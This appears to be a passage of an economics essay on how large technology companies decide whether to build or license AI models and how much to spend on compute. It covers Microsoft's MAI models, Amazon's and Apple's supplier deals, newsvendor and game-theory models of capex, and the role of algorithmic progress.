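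A frontier laboratory's value depends heavily on researchers who can slow down or leave, which is one argument against buying one outright. Price and competition law are others. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes internal documents in which some companies treated an eventual takeover of the developer as possible, and others in which companies were less keen.

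A licence can also transfer some of an owner's rights without a takeover. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Grossman and Hart thought the most important part of ownership was this ability to carry on after a relationship breaks down.

### What a merger gains and loses

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in a mathematical model with two periods. In the first period, only one developer offers an AI model, and a separate company builds a product on it. The product company chooses an amount of adaptation, *Q*, which also determines how much people use the product. It earns revenue of *θ* per unit of use and pays the developer a fee of *w*. Adaptation costs *cQ*²/(1 + *η*), where *c* sets the general level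 of cost and *η* is the developer's openness, meaning how much it publishes that makes its model easier to adapt. The product company's profit is

(*θ* − *w*)*Q* − *cQ*²/(1 + *η*),

which is highest when *Q* = (1 + *η*)(*θ* − *w*)/(2*c*). A higher fee therefore means less adaptation and a worse product.

In the second period, a rival developer arrives with a low fee. Whatever the first developer published also makes the rival's model easier to adapt, which favours switching. The product company's experience with the first model favours staying, because each unit of past use lowers the cost of staying by *k*. If the fees are equal, the company stays when *kQ* is at least *η*.

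If the product company and the first developer merge, the fee between them disappears. It was only a transfer, but the product company had treated it as a cost and adapted the model less. Without the fee, adaptation in the first period rises to (1 + *η*)*θ*/(2*c*). But the merged company must use its own model in both periods, even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

The table uses the paper's formulas and illustrative values: revenue of 5 per unit of use, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5, *c* = 1 and a maximum openness of 1.5. When the companies are separate, the product company switches to the rival in the second period.

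| | Separate | Merged, experience has no value (*k* = 0) | Merged, experience is valuable (*k* = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation, first period | 3.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Adaptation, second period | 14.1 | 6.3 | 12.1 |
| Combined profit of the two companies | 43.4 | 31.3 | 45.9 |

The merger doubles adaptation in the first period whatever the value of *k*. But if experience is worth nothing, the merged company does less than half as much adaptation in the second period as the independent one would have with the rival's model, and the merger loses money overall. With these values, the merger raises combined profit once *k* passes about 0.12 and benefits users once it passes about 0.17.

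A company deciding whether to build or buy a model can ask how much of its engineers' knowledge would carry over to a different one. Xu and colleagues propose testing this by giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing what it costs them to adapt that model and a rival's to the same new task. If practice helps equally with both, the engineers' knowledge gives the company little reason to own the first model.

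The theory leaves out differences in capability between AI models and the cost of training them, both of which matter a great deal to a company like Microsoft. It also assumes that prices stay competitive in the second period, so it accounts for the disadvantage of being tied to one model but not for a supplier's sudden price rise. In the main version, the merged company cannot use a rival's model at all. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues allow it to do so for part of its work, which reduces any harm from the merger.

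### The build-or-buy calculation

Suppliers commonly charge a fee for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the customer's data, and a fee for each use (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025, *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*). For a product with hundreds of millions of users, the per-use fee will usually matter more.

Let *F* be the yearly cost of training a model and paying the people who make it, *N* the number of requests a year, *p* the licence fee per request and *v* the cost of running an in-house model per request. Let *q* be the yearly probability of losing access to the supplier's model, and *L* the loss if that happens. Building costs *F* + *vN* a year, and buying costs *pN* + *qL*. Building is cheaper when

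*N* > (*F* − *qL*)/(*p* − *v*).

Suppose a company would spend $3 billion a year on its own frontier model, and each answer would cost 0.4 cents in-house or 1 cent under license. Building saves 0.6 cents per answer, so the company breaks even at 500 billion answers a year. If buying also carries a 10 percent chance each year of losing access, and that loss would cost $6 billion, the expected cost of buying rises by $0.6 billion a year and the break-even point falls to 400 billion answers.

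If each of Microsoft's 30 million paid Copilot users made 20 requests a day on 250 working days, that would be 150 billion requests a year, well short of either threshold. A small model would be easier to justify. If it cost $300 million a year and handled the 100 billion easiest requests, it would cost 0.3 cents per request.

| Model the company could build | Yearly cost | Requests it handles | Yearly benefit | Worth building? |
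|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, ignoring the risk of losing access | $3bn | 150bn | $0.9bn | No |
| Frontier model, counting that risk | $3bn | 150bn | $1.5bn | No |
| Small model for easy requests | $0.3bn | 100bn | $0.6bn | Yes |

On these figures, the company should build the small model and license the large one. This assumes the in-house model is good enough for the company's requests. If it is worse and customers notice, the company must add the lost revenue to *F*. A company that builds a model also pays for training before it knows how good the model will be, while a licensee can compare finished models and switch to the best one.

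But an in-house model improves the company's bargaining position even if few customers ever use it. In the office assistant example, the company would pay up to $70 million because its best alternative left it with $30 million. An in-house model that would leave it with $50 million lowers the most it will pay to $50 million. If the developer was going to demand the maximum, an in-house model that cost less than $20 million would pay for itself even if it was never used.

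### Microsoft does both

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and built its early AI products on OpenAI's models. Under an agreement reached in October 2025, it held roughly 27 percent of the company, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI committed to buying an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

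The two companies revised the agreement on 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) published the new terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API products only on Azure, other products on any cloud | Everything on any cloud, with new products normally first on Azure |
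| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | No share of revenue |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up exclusivity in return for no longer sharing revenue with OpenAI. Before the change, Microsoft had reportedly considered suing OpenAI and Amazon over a $50 billion cloud agreement that it thought might infringe its exclusive rights (Quartz, 2026). Although Microsoft partly owned OpenAI and had a detailed contract with it, the contract still left room for dispute over what OpenAI could sell through Amazon.

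The present terms protect Microsoft quite well against hold-up until 2032, because OpenAI cannot simply withdraw its models. Microsoft's 27 percent stake also helps. If OpenAI charged Microsoft an extra $100 million, Microsoft would recover about $27 million through its share of the profit. Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest suppliers, which gives OpenAI reasons to avoid a dispute.

However, the protection is temporary, and it covers finished models better than the knowledge of how to make them. Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods expire in 2030, or earlier if the panel verifies AGI. A company that wants its own competitive model by 2032 has to start building it before 2031.

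Microsoft's in-house models are called MAI, for Microsoft AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads that division, announced seven of them on 2 June 2026, for reasoning, programming, images, speech and transcription. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) gave the purpose as "long term self-sufficiency" and stressed that Microsoft had trained its reasoning models from scratch, without distilling other companies' models. Distillation would have been cheaper, but Microsoft would then have relied on another company's better model.

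He also offered Frontier Tuning as a way to set Microsoft's products apart. The service lets a business train an MAI model on records of its own work, such as the steps an agent took to complete a task, and keep control of the result. Setting its products apart matters more to Microsoft now that OpenAI can sell through Amazon and Google, because customers have no particular reason to choose Azure for a model that every cloud company offers.

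The other purpose is to lower costs. Suleyman wrote that an MAI model tuned for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and was up to ten times as efficient, and that a small programming model built for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, was comparable to Anthropic's Haiku but cheaper. Microsoft made these comparisons itself, on tasks it chose. Its general-purpose reasoning model was further from the frontier. The Decoder (2026) put it roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2025.

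By July, Microsoft had begun to use its own MAI models in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of its apps, according to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026). *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic models with its own AI in Excel, Outlook* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the products included Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot, and that the aim was to reduce costs. In Excel and Outlook, MAI models handled tens of thousands of prompts a week, according to *微软启用自研MAI模型，每周处理数万AI任务，推进Copilot重组* (金融界, 2026), a machine-written Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report that relied on unnamed sources. If that figure is right, the scale was tiny relative to Copilot's thirty million users.

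According to the same summary, Suleyman said in June that Microsoft wanted to use MAI models to spend less on Anthropic's. Starting there makes sense because replacing Claude can save Microsoft both compute and a supplier's profit margin. Replacing an OpenAI model mainly saves compute, since Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue.

In November Microsoft launched seven more models at Ignite, its annual conference (*Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026). It said that one of them, MAI Code 2, reached 98 percent of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 40 percent of the cost, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft Launches MAI Image 2.7 Among Seven In-House Models at Ignite* (2026). If performance means the share of tasks completed, and Sol completes 100 out of 200 tasks at $1 per attempt, MAI Code 2 would complete 98 of them for $80 instead of $200.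 The customer would save $120 but have two more failures, so MAI Code 2 is the better choice if each extra failure costs less than $60. That is plausible for a routine change to a web page, but much less so for a security fix.

In *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for "Good Enough" Coding Models*, Smith (2026) interprets the launches as a bet that software teams need affordable, specialised models more than frontier performance on every job. Microsoft also announced software that sends each job to a suitable model. This routing weakens hold-up because a product that already works with several models can move requests away from an expensive supplier without a long rebuild.

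Microsoft still uses its rivals' models widely. GitHub Copilot ran mainly on OpenAI's models from its launch in 2021, and Microsoft added Claude and other options before MAI's first coding model joined them, according to The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio*. So far, Microsoft builds models for frequent, fairly easy requests and buys them for hard ones, which fits the build-or-buy calculation better than the language of self-sufficiency. It may still intend to replace its suppliers at the frontier too. Suleyman promised a rapid increase in compute for MAI over the following year, and Azure's paying customers won't be able to use those chips.

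### Amazon invests in its suppliers

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. In their September 2023 contract, Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years. The FTC calls this circular spending, because some of the investor's money comes back as revenue. If Amazon invested $4 billion in a developer that spent all of it on AWS, and those services cost Amazon $2.4 billion to provide, Amazon would get its stake for a net cost of $2.4 billion.

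Amazon's shares in Anthropic gave it a claim on profits but no votes. The contracts that FTC staff examined partly made up for this lack of control. In at least one partnership, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud at parity with those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model on its own service first. One cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. At least one arrangement let employees work inside the other company, and one participant called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

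The FTC hid the names in most of these examples to protect trade secrets, so readers usually can't tell which terms were Amazon's. Its information ends in January 2025. FTC staff did not assess whether any of the arrangements broke the law, but they were concerned that a cloud company might withhold scarce compute from its partner's competitors.

The documents show that cloud companies disagreed about whether a partnership should replace their own research. One described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At one meeting, executives agreed it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when their company had already invested in a developer.

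Amazon launched its own Nova models in December 2024 and also publishes the open-weight Ergo. But it has continued to add suppliers, as the $50 billion agreement with OpenAI shows. Unlike Microsoft, Amazon buys models largely to resell them. Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models, offers customers a choice of developers, so if one raises its prices, many customers can switch to another without leaving AWS.

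The cloud company can also hold up the developer. Anthropic helps design Amazon's Trainium chips and adapts its software to them, and much of that work would be worth less on other hardware. FTC staff thought this work, along with the spending commitments, could make it harder to change cloud companies. Anthropic limits the risk by also renting computing capacity from Google and Microsoft, just as Amazon limits its own risk by offering several developers' models.

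Amazon's approach is weaker in its own products. The model behind an assistant such as Alexa has to work well with its timers, shopping lists and household devices. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Amazon had turned to Claude for its overhaul of Alexa. If Anthropic raised the price of Claude, Amazon would have to adapt Alexa to another model itself, whereas on Bedrock it can leave the choice of a replacement to customers.

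### Apple licenses the foundation

Apple first tried to build its own model. In June 2024 it announced a version of Siri that would use a person's messages, calendar and other personal information and carry out tasks inside apps. In March 2025 it postponed the main features, saying they would take longer than expected.

In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, Apple and Google (2026) announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's own models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. The new models would help power Siri. Apple said that, after careful evaluation, it had found Google's technology the most capable foundation. Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, would continue to run on Apple devices and its Private Cloud Compute servers. Apple therefore bought a starting point for its models but kept control of their adaptation and of users' data.

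Apple and Google did not publish a price for their Gemini deal. Earlier reports had suggested about $1 billion a year, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* (2026). Alphabet spent more than seven times that on shared AI research in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Not all of that research goes into Gemini, but Apple probably could not match the model for $1 billion a year.

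The risk of losing access could strengthen the case for building a model, though probably not by much. If Apple saw a 5 percent chance each year that Google would end the agreement, and expected to lose $10 billion if it did, the risk would add $0.5 billion a year to the cost of buying. Apple could then justify spending about $1.5 billion a year on a replacement, which is still less than Google spends on AI research in a quarter.

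Licensing did not produce a new Siri quickly. When the agreement became public, Android Authority (2026) suggested that the new assistant could arrive that spring, in iOS 26.4. Apple presented it in June as part of iOS 27, and its software chief, Craig Federighi, discussed the collaboration with reporters the same day (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). Apple released iOS 27 with the overhauled Siri on 14 September (AppleInsider, 2026, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*), 27 months after the first announcement and eight months after the agreement with Google. Christoffel (2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*) called it a huge upgrade on the old Siri.

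Those eight months suggest that Apple lacked more than a capable model. Connecting an assistant safely to people's messages and apps takes a long time whoever trained the model, and it is also a specific investment that exposes the customer to hold-up. Apple has some protection because the dependence is mutual, an arrangement Williamson compared to an exchange of hostages. Google has long paid Apple to make Google's search engine the default on iPhones, and exploiting Apple over Gemini would put that relationship at risk.

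Apple also keeps the option of training a frontier model later, once it knows how people use the new Siri and whether good models have become cheap. If demand disappoints, a company that built early has already spent the money. But while Apple waits, its researchers get less practice at training large models, and Google's terms may be worse when the agreement comes up for renewal.

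## How do executives decide how much to spend?

Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, gave the fullest public account of such a decision at an investor conference in March 2026. She said her team starts by adding up how much compute the company's own products need and how much its cloud customers want to rent (Alphabet, 2026). It then works out which chips and buildings would supply that compute and what they would cost. For 2026, the result was $175 billion to $185 billion, about twice what Alphabet spent in 2025.

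The team also estimates the return Alphabet would get on the compute it gives to each area, such as Search, the cloud business or Waymo, its driverless taxi company. Some returns are near-term and fairly certain, while others depend on experiments that may take a decade. The team then frequently compares results with its estimates. If an area needs more compute than expected, Alphabet can move capacity there, which is easier because its own products run mostly on the same TPUs.

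Ashkenazi called this a "highly rigorous framework". She did not disclose Alphabet's required return or any of its estimates, so outsiders know the order of the steps but cannot check the results.

A rough calculation shows how much the spending has to earn. If Alphabet spends $200 billion in a year, with 65 percent going to servers that last six years and 35 percent to data centres that last 25, the cost spread evenly over those lives is about $24.5 billion a year for the first six years. To recover its money, Alphabet must earn that much from the new compute in each of those years, after paying for electricity and staff. By comparison, the company's 2025 depreciation, the yearly share of its assets' cost that it records as an expense, was about $21 billion for everything it owned.

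### A return that belongs to no single division

Estimating returns area by area works well for a server that only the cloud business uses, but badly for Gemini, which Ashkenazi described as a "foundational layer" under the whole company. Better models and the chips that run them also increase each other's value. The invented figures below, in billions of dollars, show the difficulty for one division.

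| Plan | Cost | Return | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips only | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Better model only | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Both | 15 | 20 | 5 |

On its own, the better model loses money because the division has too few chips to offer it to many customers. If the company has already decided to buy the chips, the model adds 8, which more than covers its cost of 5. The chips add 12 without the model and 18 with it. If the finance team credited each investment with what it adds to the other, the two contributions would total 26, although the company receives only 20. The extra 6 is counted twice because it depends on both investments, and no accounting rule can determine which one earned it.

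Divisions that share a model can also be optimistic about its returns because headquarters pays for it. Suppose a new model costs headquarters $20 billion and five divisions each expect to gain $3 billion from it. All five will report a healthy return, but the company will lose $5 billion.

Executives can avoid both errors by comparing whole plans, one with the new frontier model and one without it. But for the plan without it, they have to guess how many customers would leave if Google offered them last year's model. Ashkenazi said that about half of Alphabet's machine-learning compute in 2026 would go to the cloud business. She gave no separate return for Gemini, and probably no one could calculate one.

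### A forecast that moved by a fifth

Alphabet expected to spend about $75 billion in 2025 and spent $91 billion. Ashkenazi gave two reasons for the difference. One was timing, because builders may finish a data centre early or chips may arrive early, which moves spending to an earlier year without changing the total. The other was that demand was higher than the company had expected. Only higher demand is evidence that AI has become more valuable, and she did not say how much of the extra $16 billion it explained.

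A data centre takes more than a year to build, so a company can do little about a shortage within the same year. Executives therefore have to commit money well before they know what customers will want. At the end of September 2026 Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, according to Fitzgerald, and another $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not yet begun. These run over several years and cover energy and inventory as well as compute.

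### The case for building too much

Executives have defended spending ahead of demand in much the same way since 2024. NBC DFW reported two examples from one week in July of that year, when capex was a fraction of its present level. Pichai told investors that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much, and that Google could use the infrastructure for other things if it had overbuilt. Zuckerberg saw a "meaningful chance" that many companies were overbuilding, but still thought the spending was rational because a company that fell behind would be badly placed for the next 10 to 15 years.

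By September 2025 Zuckerberg was talking about larger sums. He said it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent "a couple hundred billion dollars", but that the risk of building too slowly was higher (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). If superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, is possible in three years and a company builds as though it will take five, he argued, the company will not be ready for what he expects to be the most important technology in history. He also accepted that AI could be a bubble, as railways and the early internet had been.

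Operations researchers call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Each paper too few costs a sale, and each paper too many ends up as waste. Let *Cu* be the cost of being one unit short and *Co* the cost of having one unit idle. Let *F* be the probability that demand will be too low to use the next unit. Buying that unit brings an expected gain of *Cu*(1 − *F*) and an expected loss of *CoF*. The seller should keep buying until the two are equal, which happens when

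*F* = *Cu*/(*Cu* + *Co*).

If a shortage costs 3 and idle capacity costs 1, *F* is 3/4. The company should build enough to meet demand in 75 percent of possible outcomes, which is the 75th percentile of demand. If it can recover half the cost of spare chips by putting them to another use, the idle cost drops to 0.5, and the company should build to the 86th percentile.

The amount of extra capacity depends on how uncertain demand is. In the table, the company expects demand of 100 units, and the possible outcomes follow a bell curve. In the narrow case, demand falls between 90 and 110 about two-thirds of the time, and in the wide case between 70 and 130.

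| Shortage cost | Idle cost | Percentile to build to | Capacity, narrow case | Capacity, wide case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50th | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 75th | 107 | 120 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 86th | 111 | 132 |
| 9 | 1 | 90th | 113 | 138 |

Pichai and Zuckerberg are right that a company should build more than it expects to need if shortages cost more than idle chips, but this justifies a smaller margin than their language suggests. Even in the wide case, raising the shortage cost from 3 to 9 increases the right capacity by only 15 percent. The demand forecast matters more. If expected demand were 50 instead of 100, with the same spread, every figure in the last column would drop by 50.

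A company that correctly builds to the 75th percentile of forecast demand will have idle chips three times out of four, so a surplus would not prove that its executives had been reckless. So far, companies have had shortages instead. Ashkenazi said in March that Google Cloud had ended several quarters in a row with more demand than it could supply. Either demand was higher than Alphabet had forecast, or the company could not build as fast as it wanted.

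Unlike unsold newspapers, idle AI chips can still be used later. In October 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that, at worst, Meta might have to build new infrastructure more slowly for a while as it grew into what it had, according to Gizmodo's *Zuck Acknowledges Meta Might Not Use AI Investments for New AI*. As long as demand does arrive, the loss from building too early is small. A server that lasts six years loses about a sixth of its useful life if it sits idle for one, and somewhat more if better chips come out in the meantime.

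Meta can fall back on using spare chips in its core business, but the 86th percentile is only right if every spare chip is useful there. The first thousand might improve the choice of adverts a good deal, but the millionth would probably add very little. Meta might not be able to rent out the surplus, because if AI were generally disappointing, other companies would have spare chips at the same time.

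### What the executives have not shown

To apply the rule, a company needs to estimate the range of possible demand, the cost of a shortage and the cost of idle capacity. Executives have published good evidence on some of these and almost none on others.

Zuckerberg's conclusion may be right, but nobody can check it, because it depends heavily on two numbers he did not give. They are *p*, the probability that superintelligence is possible in three years, and *L*, the amount Meta would lose by building slowly if it is. Let *W* be the money Meta would waste by building quickly if superintelligence takes longer. Building quickly is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*. If *W* is $200 billion, *L* must exceed $200 billion when *p* is 50 percent, $600 billion when *p* is 25 percent, and $1.8 trillion when *p* is 10 percent. The last figure is about seven years of Meta's revenue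 at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

In *Muse Wonder* (2026), an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint, Mark Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to commit "like $100 billion, $200 billion" to AI although "we haven't seen the models yet". He asked Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, whether he was sure it would work. Wang could offer only an intuition about his team's progress, according to 凤凰网's *扎克伯格承认豪赌AI没底* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

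Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, seems to have worried more about failure than Zuckerberg did in public. In *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Wang recalls that Li took him aside many times to warn that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms". If she was right, the idle cost at Meta is high even with the core business as a fallback.

Meta launched Muse Wonder, the first of its new models that it called frontier-class, on 12 October 2026. Nine days later, Zuckerberg said that "our investments are paying off" (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). He was presenting results for July to September, before the model came out, so the 26 percent growth in revenue cannot be a return on Muse Wonder. Muse, the company's personal agent, had been available in the United States for about three weeks of that period. Better recommenders may well have contributed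 to the growth.

That growth even weakens the argument about falling behind, because Meta is the one large company that clearly did. Its previous models, Llama 4, had a lukewarm reception in April 2025, and it then went about eighteen months without a model it considered frontier-class. Its advertising business grew quickly anyway, and the company has not visibly suffered. It may still have missed opportunities that do not appear in its accounts by being late, and an agent that does people's shopping could matter more in 2028 than a chatbot did in 2025.

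Muse adds to the uncertainty because it uses a lot of compute per user. Meta expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and says it can then become profitable once its revenue has grown. Most of the return on the original commitment therefore still depends on forecasts.

Amazon has better evidence of demand, because it rents most of its compute to other companies. AWS revenue grew 39.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and reached an annual rate of $184 billion (Amazon, 2026). Chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Customers had signed $578 billion of orders that Amazon had not yet fulfilled, according to a Chinese account of the call (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Signed orders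 are much stronger evidence than forecasts, though some of AWS's biggest customers are AI developers that need to keep raising money to pay their bills.

Jassy's longer-term forecast is less certain. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. Two years of 40 percent growth would take AWS from $184 billion to about $361 billion. Reaching a trillion dollars in five years would then require about 40 percent growth for three more years, while reaching it in ten would require only about 14 percent a year for the remaining eight. The ten-year timeline is far more plausible, and it would justify a slower buildout.

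He called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said it might be more convenient if it had arrived over 25 years. He also argued that Amazon had to invest to stay in the lead, though the lead he described was mainly in cloud computing. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that on the same call he predicted that within two to three years, six to eight models could each handle at least 95 percent of customers' work. If he is right, Amazon would lose a great deal of revenue if it ran short of chips, but might lose very little by not having a leading model of its own.

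Few published figures could help to estimate the ratio of shortage cost to idle cost, and one of them comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips. In May 2024 its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that a cloud company could spend $1 on an Nvidia server and rent it out for $5. If electricity, buildings and staff were free, a missing server would cost $4 in lost profit and an idle one $1, so the company should build to the 80th percentile of its demand forecast. But those costs are large, and the $5 figure assumes that rental prices hold up while everyone else is buying servers too.

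### Spending because a rival spends

In 2024, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, attributed the spending instead to a "cycle of competitive escalation" in which cloud companies could not risk waiting to see how AI developed. He also calculated that the industry needed $600 billion a year in AI revenue to justify what it had spent on chips and data centres. When Pichai and Zuckerberg made their remarks that July, Cahn said they agreed with him that game theory and the fear of missing out, rather than revenue or use, were driving capital spending.

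Their remarks do not settle the matter, because under the newsvendor rule even a company with no competitors would build more than it expected to need if shortages were costly enough. With competition, one company's spending also changes what another earns.

Suppose two companies share a market worth 100 in profit before their AI spending. Each can spend 10 or 30. If they spend the same amount, they split the market equally, and if only one spends 30, it takes 80 percent. If the market is growing, each company that spends 30 also adds 30 to the market's total profit.

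| What the companies spend | Fixed market | Growing market |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend 10 | 40 each | 40 each |
| One spends 30, the other 10 | 50 and 10 | 74 and 16 |
| Both spend 30 | 20 each | 50 each |

In the fixed market, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each company earns more by spending 30, whatever its rival does. It earns 50 instead of 40 against a low spender, and 20 instead of 10 against a high spender. So both spend 30 and each earns 20, although each would have earned 40 if both had spent less.

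In a growing market, each company has the same reason to spend 30, but now both end up with 50, which is more than they would have earned if both had spent 10. Raising the budget from 10 to 30 costs each company 20, so the two gain from high spending if each company's increase adds more than 20 to the market, and lose if it adds less.

The race also depends on customers being willing to switch. If the high spender took only 60 percent of the fixed market, it would earn 30, less than the 40 it earns when both companies spend little, so neither would start the race. Apple seems to be in roughly this position. People choose an iPhone for many reasons besides its assistant, and Apple can license a model from Google, so it has stayed out.

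Cloud computing currently looks more like the growing market. Google Cloud's revenue grew 48 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and AWS has since grown almost as fast, which could not happen if each were mainly taking customers from the other. The companies could still spend more on the extra business than it earns them, though. Consumer assistants are probably closer to the fixed market, because ChatGPT and Gemini compete for the same hours of people's time.

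Companies that compete repeatedly can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma, because each can limit its spending for as long as the other does. Large technology companies publish their capital spending every quarter, so they can see what their rivals have spent. But chips ordered in secret appear in the accounts only later, and competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on how much to invest.

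Shared limits on capability could also weaken the race, by making it harder to turn extra compute into a lead. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was eager to work on shared measures but saw drawbacks in the measure Pachocki had chosen. The proposal is about safety and would not restrict how many data centres a company could build.

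### Does money buy capability?

The case for spending early assumes that more compute produces better models, and in late 2026 two leading laboratories gave different accounts of how much it contributes. In October, Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In December, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same compute, had been the main source of growth in capability in recent years.

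DeepMind and Kaplan can both be right, because DeepMind was talking about Argon and Kaplan about the longer trend. Suppose that in a normal year a laboratory doubles its compute, and better algorithms make each unit of compute four times as effective. The combined effect is eightfold, or three doublings, two of which come from algorithms. If the laboratory quadruples its compute one year and algorithms improve at the usual rate, the effect is sixteenfold. Compute accounts for all of the extra doubling, as DeepMind said, but algorithms still account for most of the progress in normal years, as Kaplan said.

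Each account also suits the company that gave it. Google owns more AI chips than anyone else, while Anthropic rents its compute and was arguing against a limit that covered only one stage of training.

Anthropic did support its account by disclosing that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said the same and added that many used far fewer. The claim doesn't cover every model, and Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest may well have used more.

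That many operations would cost surprisingly little, about $140 million. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, the run would take about 69 million chip-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Amazon's capex budget for 2026 averages that much every six hours. All the compute that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could finish the run in two and a half days.

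The final training run is therefore a small part of a laboratory's spending. Much of the rest goes to serving users and to experiments, including the many that fail. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which new methods work. So buying more chips can lead to better algorithms, though less predictably than it allows a larger training run.

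Some methods also bring large gains only at a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might wrongly discard the idea.

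A company can also improve a model without starting from a better base. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. This stage uses compute, but it also needs good tasks and people who can design them.

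The more that progress comes from algorithms, the less a company loses by waiting. An earlier estimate was that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025, estimates 16- to 60-fold. After one year, a company could match a $1 billion training run for about $330 million on the lower estimate, or for $17 million to $63 million on the higher ones. The higher estimates probably overstate progress at the frontier, because if the first model to reach a given level used compute inefficiently, the next one will look like a large algorithmic advance even if its methods are ordinary.

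Whichever estimate is closer, catching up costs much less than leading, provided the company has people who know the newer methods. Meta did not have enough of them in 2025, when it spent $72.2 billion on capex and was unhappy with Llama 4. That spring, Wang sent Zuckerberg a memo whose first principle was that a laboratory needs a few excellent people, not a large staff. Meta then hired a new team and nearly doubled its capex, so it is impossible to tell from Muse Wonder which change made the difference.

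The leading laboratories may also find it harder to keep increasing the compute they buy. They have expanded faster than the world's supply of chips because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI expects that share to grow much larger within a few years, after which the laboratories could not keep expanding at that rate unless chip production sped up too.

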